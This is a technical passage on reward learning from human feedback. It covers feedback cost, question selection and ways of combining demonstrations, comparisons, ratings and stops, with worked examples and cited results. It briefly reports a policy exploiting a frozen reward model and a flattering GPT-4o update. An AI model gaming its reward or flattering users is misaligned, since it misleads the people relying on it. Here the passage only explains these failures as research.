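Ranking needed by far the fewest answers, but picking one word took slightly less time overall. Each extra word in the list added about 0.6 seconds to a pick and 4.4 seconds to a ranking, so picking saves more time as lists get longer. Choosing questions by bits per second cut annotation time by more than 57% compared with using labels alone. The task was classification, so these times don't apply directly to robot trajectories or long answers.

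Much of the effort of giving feedback on trajectories goes into watching them. Bıyık reports that learning from spoken-style remarks, such as a request for larger slices, was almost twice as fast as learning from comparisons, because people had to watch only one trajectory. Choosing comparisons by information gain also made learning about ten times as data-efficient as it was with earlier methods.

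More detailed feedback on text or images is worth the extra time only if it improves the reward model more than spending the same time on simpler feedback would. Based on the times reported earlier, the stated amounts in Whitfill and Slocum's study have to provide only about 10% more information than a plain choice, whereas the eight questions in Collins and colleagues' study have to provide 3.5 times as much.

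Some methods include cost without measuring it. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol et al., 2023) let a simulated robot choose between demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no ratings. When the robot ignored cost, it usually asked for one demonstration and then mostly for comparisons. With assigned costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a rating, it asked for more ratings. The researchers divided the information by the logarithm of the cost, so the robot treated a demonstration as having only 1.9 times the cost of a rating, instead of four times. If times have been measured in seconds, it is better to divide by the time itself.

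An earlier user study suggests that demonstrations can be easier than those costs imply. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021), 144 people either taught a simulated spacecraft to land or helped a program caption images. Each person gave four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, thumbs up or down, comparisons, and marking the best part of an attempt or an image. To measure mental load, the researchers asked people to rate their effort and timed how quickly they pressed a key when a circle on the screen turned pink.

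Marking the best part was the most demanding and least usable kind of feedback in both tasks. Demonstrations and thumbs-up/down ratings were the least demanding and most usable. But the demonstrations only required steering with four possible actions or typing a one-word caption, which is much easier than guiding a robot arm or writing a long answer. People can also find a task easy and still do it badly, so a builder needs to measure both effort and β.

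*Here's What I've Learned* (2022) notes that people may find highly informative questions arbitrary and misleading. For example, a robot that has already learned to avoid rugs might offer two routes that both cross a rug, to find out how much the person minds detours. The person may conclude that the robot has learned nothing. A short explanation of what the robot is trying to find out would help.

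### A procedure for choosing

1. **List the decisions that are still open.** Find situations the system will face in which the remaining candidate reward functions recommend different actions. If there are none, more feedback won't change what it does.
2. **Find environments where the difference shows.** If the candidates disagree about rugs, collect feedback in rooms with rugs, and vary the length of the detour.
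3. **Run a pilot with the real interface.** For each type of feedback, measure the time per answer, including watching and setting up, and estimate β on a known reward function. Drop any type that people find too tiring to keep giving.
4. **Score the possible questions.** For each one, calculate how much the answer is expected to reduce regret and divide by the time it takes. If that is too hard to compute, use information gain. With neural networks, the builder can train several reward models on the same data and treat them as the candidates.
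5. **Ask the best question, update and score again.** Keep a small share of questions random, perhaps one in ten. Questions chosen to separate the candidates may never reveal that all of them are wrong.
6. **Stop when the best remaining question costs more than it is worth.** The benefit depends on how often the system will use the answer. In the room with the blocked detour, watching once for a stop gains 0.45 points per later trip, which is hardly worth 20 seconds for a single trip but may well be for a hundred.

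## Combining several feedback types in one reward model

A robot that chooses its questions well will soon have several kinds of answers on record, such as a demonstration, two stops and a dozen comparisons. If the signals are independent given the reward function, the builder can combine them by multiplying their likelihoods:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | R) = P(c₁ | R) · … · P(cₙ | R)

Each factor keeps its own choice set and its own β. In the rug example, the likelihood of a stop is 0.05 if crossing is harmless, 0.27 if it is mildly bad and 0.88 if it is very bad. The likelihood of preferring "around" to "cross" is 0.27, 0.73 and 0.98 in the same three cases. Multiplying the two likelihoods in each case and dividing by the sum of the products gives posteriors of 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81. The probability of "very bad" is 0.74 using the stop alone and 0.50 using the comparison alone.

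Different kinds of feedback can also rule out different mistakes. In a case study in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a designer teaches a simulated robot arm to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. The designer first writes a reward function that works in two training environments. Many other reward functions produce the same behaviour there but bad trajectories elsewhere. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison rules these out, and every remaining reward function gives the best trajectory in all four environments, including two the designer never used. The researchers picked this feedback as an illustration, so a real designer would probably need more.

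### When signals are not independent

Two pieces of feedback can come from one judgment. Suppose a person stops the robot at the rug and then grades the same attempt "bad". The stop and the grade have the same likelihoods, so multiplying them raises the probability of "very bad" from 0.74 to 0.91, even if the grade adds no new information. In that case the builder should count only one of them.

One mistaken belief can also produce several signals. Someone who wrongly thinks the robot's wheels are muddy may stop it, grade it "bad" and demonstrate a detour. Multiplying all three likelihoods gives "very bad" a probability of 0.93 and "harmless" less than 0.001. If the builder instead allows a 10% chance that a false belief made the person act throughout as if crossing were very bad, the probability of "very bad" falls to 0.79 and that of "harmless" rises to 0.08. In general, the builder can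 treat the shared cause as another unknown and average over it, as in the earlier calculation for a supervisor who may have left the room.

### Choosing a stop over a correction

Independence also fails when people can choose how to give feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan call this decision a meta-choice and model it in two stages. The person first picks a type of feedback i with probability

P(i | R) = e^(β₀·r̄ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(β₀·r̄ⱼ)

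and then picks a particular signal of that type in the usual way. Here r̄ᵢ is the average reward the person would get by using type i, and β₀ describes how reliably they pick the better type. The likelihood of the signal is the product of the two probabilities.

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and has two candidate reward functions. Under the first, the person wants the robot to make the trip but not to cross the rug, so crossing, going around and halting are worth −2, 2 and 0. Under the second, the person doesn't want the trip, and the values are −2, −1 and 0. If the person can only press a stop button, they press it with probability 0.88 under both, so a stop doesn't favor either one. But if they could also have steered the robot around the rug, they would choose the stop button over steering with probability 0.10 under the first and 0.74 under the second (with β₀ = 1). A stop then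 raises the probability that they don't want the trip from 0.50 to 0.88.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan tested the model in a grid with a goal and some lava, where a simulated person could correct the robot or turn it off. In one layout, every available correction led through lava, so turning the robot off was better. A learner that modelled the meta-choice became more confident that lava was bad. In the other layout, correcting was better, and the learner inferred from the unused off switch that reaching the goal mattered. Its regret in new environments was lower than that of a learner that ignored the meta-choice, and the advantage grew with β₀.

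The model makes results worse when people don't choose between feedback types this way. When simulated people picked a type at random, assuming a meta-choice changed the posteriors a lot and led to high regret. If nobody told the person in the rug example about the steering control, the robot should still consider the two reward functions equally likely. People may also press stop because correcting a heavy arm takes more effort. A builder should use this model only after checking that users know all the controls and switch between them for good reasons.

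### Four designs

With neural networks, builders have combined feedback in four main ways.

| Design | What the builder trains | What determines each type's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | A first estimate from demonstrations, then refinements from comparisons | The confidence placed in the demonstrations |
| One loss | A single reward model on comparisons made from every signal | How many comparisons each signal becomes |
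| Averaging | A separate reward model for each type | The scale of each model's scores |
| Joint inference | A single reward model with a likelihood for each type | The assumed reliability of each type |

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

A learner that starts with random behaviour produces few clips worth comparing. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore first trained a policy to imitate an expert's play in nine video games. They then trained a reward model on comparisons between clips of the policy's play, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program that knew the game's score made the comparisons. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. In two games where rewards are hard to find, comparisons without demonstrations led to no progress.

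The demonstrations in this design train the policy, not the reward model. A variant also trained the reward model on labels that ranked clips of the expert above clips of the early policy. This helped in three games that require a lot of exploration, but hurt in Breakout, where the expert had missed a strong strategy. Adding a second type of feedback can also undermine what the policy learned from the first. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the policy much worse than imitation alone, unless the demonstrations also supplied labels.

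The comparisons had to continue while the policy learned. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and used it to train a new policy, the policy learned to exploit the model in three games. During the original training, new comparisons could correct the reward model as such exploits appeared.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, develop the method of Palan and colleagues, in which demonstrations set the prior over reward functions and comparisons then narrow it. In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. Three demonstrations did worse than one when the task was to move a robot arm, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations for that task. Poor demonstrations produce a misleading prior, which the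 comparisons then have to correct.

They also argue that asking for demonstrations first yields at least as much information as asking for them last. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but an early one helps the learner choose better questions. This holds for one question, but with several, the proof assumes that picking the best question each time gives the best sequence, which isn't guaranteed.

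Their formula for the prior gives a demonstration the weight e^(β·R) but doesn't divide by the sum over the alternatives, a shortcut that builders should be careful about copying. In the rug example, going around is worth 2 under all three reward functions, so demonstrating it would leave their probabilities unchanged. The full formula, which includes the division, gives posteriors of 0.14, 0.37 and 0.48.

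### Turning everything into comparisons

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train one reward model on all three types of feedback by converting demonstrations and corrections into comparisons, the form preferences already take. A program generates slightly distorted copies of each demonstration, and the reward model learns to score the original above them. The model also learns to score each correction above both the robot's original motion and distorted copies of the correction. The total loss is the sum of the losses for the three feedback types.

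This is easy to build, but the number of copies determines how much a demonstration counts. Suppose every distorted copy of the trip around the rug crosses the rug. With one copy, the posterior for "very bad" is 0.50, and with ten it is 0.95, although the person has given no more feedback. Mehta and Losey gave the three types equal importance. A builder could instead divide the loss for each demonstration by its number of copies, then weight it by how reliable people's demonstrations are.

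In simulation, two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to lower regret than six signals of one type or three each of two types. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone, partly because each correction was given in response to what the robot had just learned, while all the demonstrations came before any learning. Converting ratings in the same way would discard their information about whether a trip was acceptable.

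### Averaging separate reward models

Metz and colleagues trained a reward model for each of six types of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. They used ten simulated environments, including walking robots and highway driving, with 10,000 pieces of feedback per type. The two descriptive types generally produced the best policies, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task.

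Descriptions may not work as well when people provide them. A program grouped similar states and actions into 10,000 clusters and labelled each with its average true reward. To do the same, a person would have to put an accurate number on thousands of small situations, which is far harder than telling a robot to keep away from a table. With the other feedback types, the reward model had to learn from segments of up to 50 steps.

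Metz and colleagues then averaged the predictions of all six reward models, weighting them equally or giving more weight to models with lower estimated uncertainty. In one running task, the average performed as well as the best single feedback type. In a walking task, it did no better than the typical single type, and sometimes worse. Early tests suggested that combining a few well-chosen types works better than combining all six.

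Averaging also requires a common scale. Suppose a model trained on comparisons scores going around 1 point higher than crossing, and one trained on ten-point ratings scores crossing 3 points higher than going around. Crossing then has the higher average score, by 1 point. If the builder divides the ratings by ten, going around has the higher average, by 0.35 points.

### Joint inference

Baur and colleagues avoid averaging by fitting one distribution over reward functions to all the feedback. Their method, MAVRL, maximises

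Σₘ E[log P(yₘ | R, Q)] − λ_KL·KL(q ‖ p) + λ_TD·T

Here yₘ is the feedback of type m, and q is the learned distribution over rewards. The first term adds the log-likelihoods, which is the same as multiplying the likelihoods. The second term keeps q close to the prior p. In the third term, T measures how well the predicted rewards agree with the learned action values Q. The likelihoods for demonstrations and stops require Q. The ratings use the ordered-logit model, and the stops use the hazard model.

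Baur and colleagues say this removes the need to weight the feedback types by hand. But each likelihood has a parameter for the person's reliability, such as β, and a higher value gives that feedback type more influence. The advantage is that a builder can measure reliability in a calibration test, whereas an arbitrary weight has no correct value.

They tested four types of simulated feedback, alone and combined. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of a policy trained on the true reward. Scores can exceed 100 because the latter policy wasn't optimal.

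| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a pendulum) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
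| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

Combining all four feedback types helped most in the grids. In LunarLander, demonstrations alone did better than all four together, and adding comparisons to demonstrations lowered the score to 75.6. Joint inference beat averaging separate reward models, which scored 54.9 in the cliff grid and 59.9 in LunarLander.

The combined learner also had more data. It received 385 pieces of feedback in each grid, while a learner with only one type received between 1 and 256. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test that gave every learner the same total, 64 pieces in most environments and 256 in LunarLander. A search program chose how to divide the total among the types.

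| Environment | Best single type | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | Ratings, 61.6 | Demonstrations and ratings, 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | Comparisons, 70.0 | Demonstrations and ratings, 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | Comparisons, 74.5 | Comparisons and ratings, 75.5 | 46.3 |
| LunarLander | Demonstrations, 115.7 | Demonstrations and ratings, 101.4 | 112.4 |

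In Acrobot and CartPole, every option scored above 97. In the grids, a good pair of feedback types beat all four combined, so the extra data probably explains much of the earlier advantage. This test counts a whole demonstration the same as one rating, so it doesn't show which mix makes the best use of people's time.

A third test corrupted one type of feedback while the learner still assumed it was reliable. The table shows how much of its normal performance the learner kept, first in the cliff grid and then in the sparse-reward grid.

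| Corrupted feedback | Learner with only that type | Learner with all four types |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79%, 25% | 90%, 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19%, 10% | 38%, 50% |
| Ratings | 72%, 51% | 100%, 100% |
| Stops | 35%, 22% | 100%, 90% |
| All four | – | 43%, 50% |

The other types made up for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for bad demonstrations. The simulated demonstrator had a β of 0.1, but the learner assumed 10 and so treated nearly random actions as an expert's. Each grid also had only one demonstration, so its errors couldn't average out. Assuming a lower β for demonstrations would probably have limited the damage. Each condition had only ten runs, and the less stable averages have standard errors of 13 to 17 points.

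### Evidence from people

In both of these large studies, programs with access to the true reward generated all the feedback, with the kinds of error the researchers had specified. The results therefore don't show whether several types of feedback from real people combine as well.

The three earlier projects did include people. Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors to compare clips. In most games their answers worked about as well as the program's, but in three they worked clearly worse. The contractors tended to favour clips in which the player seemed to be exploring, and the reward model then trapped the policy in repetitive behaviour. In one game they also penalised deaths, which the game's score didn't.

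Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people teach a robot arm in two ways, using either five demonstrations or one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The participants thought the robot did the task better when taught the second way, and they preferred that way of teaching, though they didn't find it easier. Many had struggled to steer the arm. Some robots taught only by demonstration had learned to avoid the obstacle so strongly that they never reached for the goal when it stood closer.

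Mehta and Losey also recruited 15 people, five for each of three tasks. With six feedback signals per method, their combined method led to lower regret than two earlier methods in every task, and lower regret than a third in one task. Their user study didn't include a version of their own method restricted to one feedback type, so some of the gain may come from the algorithm rather than from combining feedback types.

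None of these studies compared combined feedback with each feedback type alone when people spent the same amount of time giving it. A builder can run that test by giving separate groups of users the same amount of time, such as 20 minutes, to provide either the combination or a single type, and then comparing the resulting policies.

Developers of language models use the first design when they fine-tune a model on written answers and then train it on comparisons. Mixing types within the reward model produced only small gains in the studies described earlier. Adding comparisons to ratings improved the results of Wang and colleagues and of Chakrabarty and colleagues by less than one point each. A new signal can also weaken existing ones, as in OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

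### A checklist for combining sources

1. Put the sources on a common scale. For joint inference, the calibration described earlier does this. For averaging, score one fixed set of trajectories with each reward model, then subtract each model's mean and divide by its standard deviation. This gives every model equal influence, including one that has learned mostly noise, so weight the results by accuracy on a trusted sample. Subtracting the mean also removes the zero point that ratings provide, so store the boundary for acceptable behaviour separately.

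2. Check how much each source counts in total. A stop is about 19 times as likely if crossing is very bad as if it is harmless. Suppose a product also collects 1,000 thumbs, each 1% more likely under the wrong reward function because of a small bias. Multiplied together, they favour the wrong function by about 21,000 to 1 and overwhelm the stop. Raising their combined likelihood to the power 0.3 reduces this to about 20 to 1. The builder can choose the power that gives the lowest regret in a pilot with a known reward function.

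3. Look for conflicts before combining. Suppose a person stops the robot at the rug but later prefers "cross" to "around". Together these signals give "mildly bad" a probability of 0.59, although each alone gives it only about 0.25. That compromise is wrong if the person pressed stop to answer the door, or if the signals came from two people who want different things. After the stop, the model predicts a preference for "cross" only 10% of the time. If such conflicts occur in 30% of cases, the builder should ask people about them instead of letting the model split the difference.

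4. Drop one source at a time. Retrain without it, train a policy on the result, and measure how well the policy does. The policy is the better test because Metz and colleagues found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward said little about the policy it produced. If performance improves without a source, the learner is probably misreading it or giving it too much weight. If nothing changes, another source may cover the same ground, so try removing both. Testing each source only by itself isn't enough. In the cliff grid with equal budgets, demonstrations scored 45.4 and ratings 61.6, and a builder who discarded both would have lost the pair that scored 99.1.
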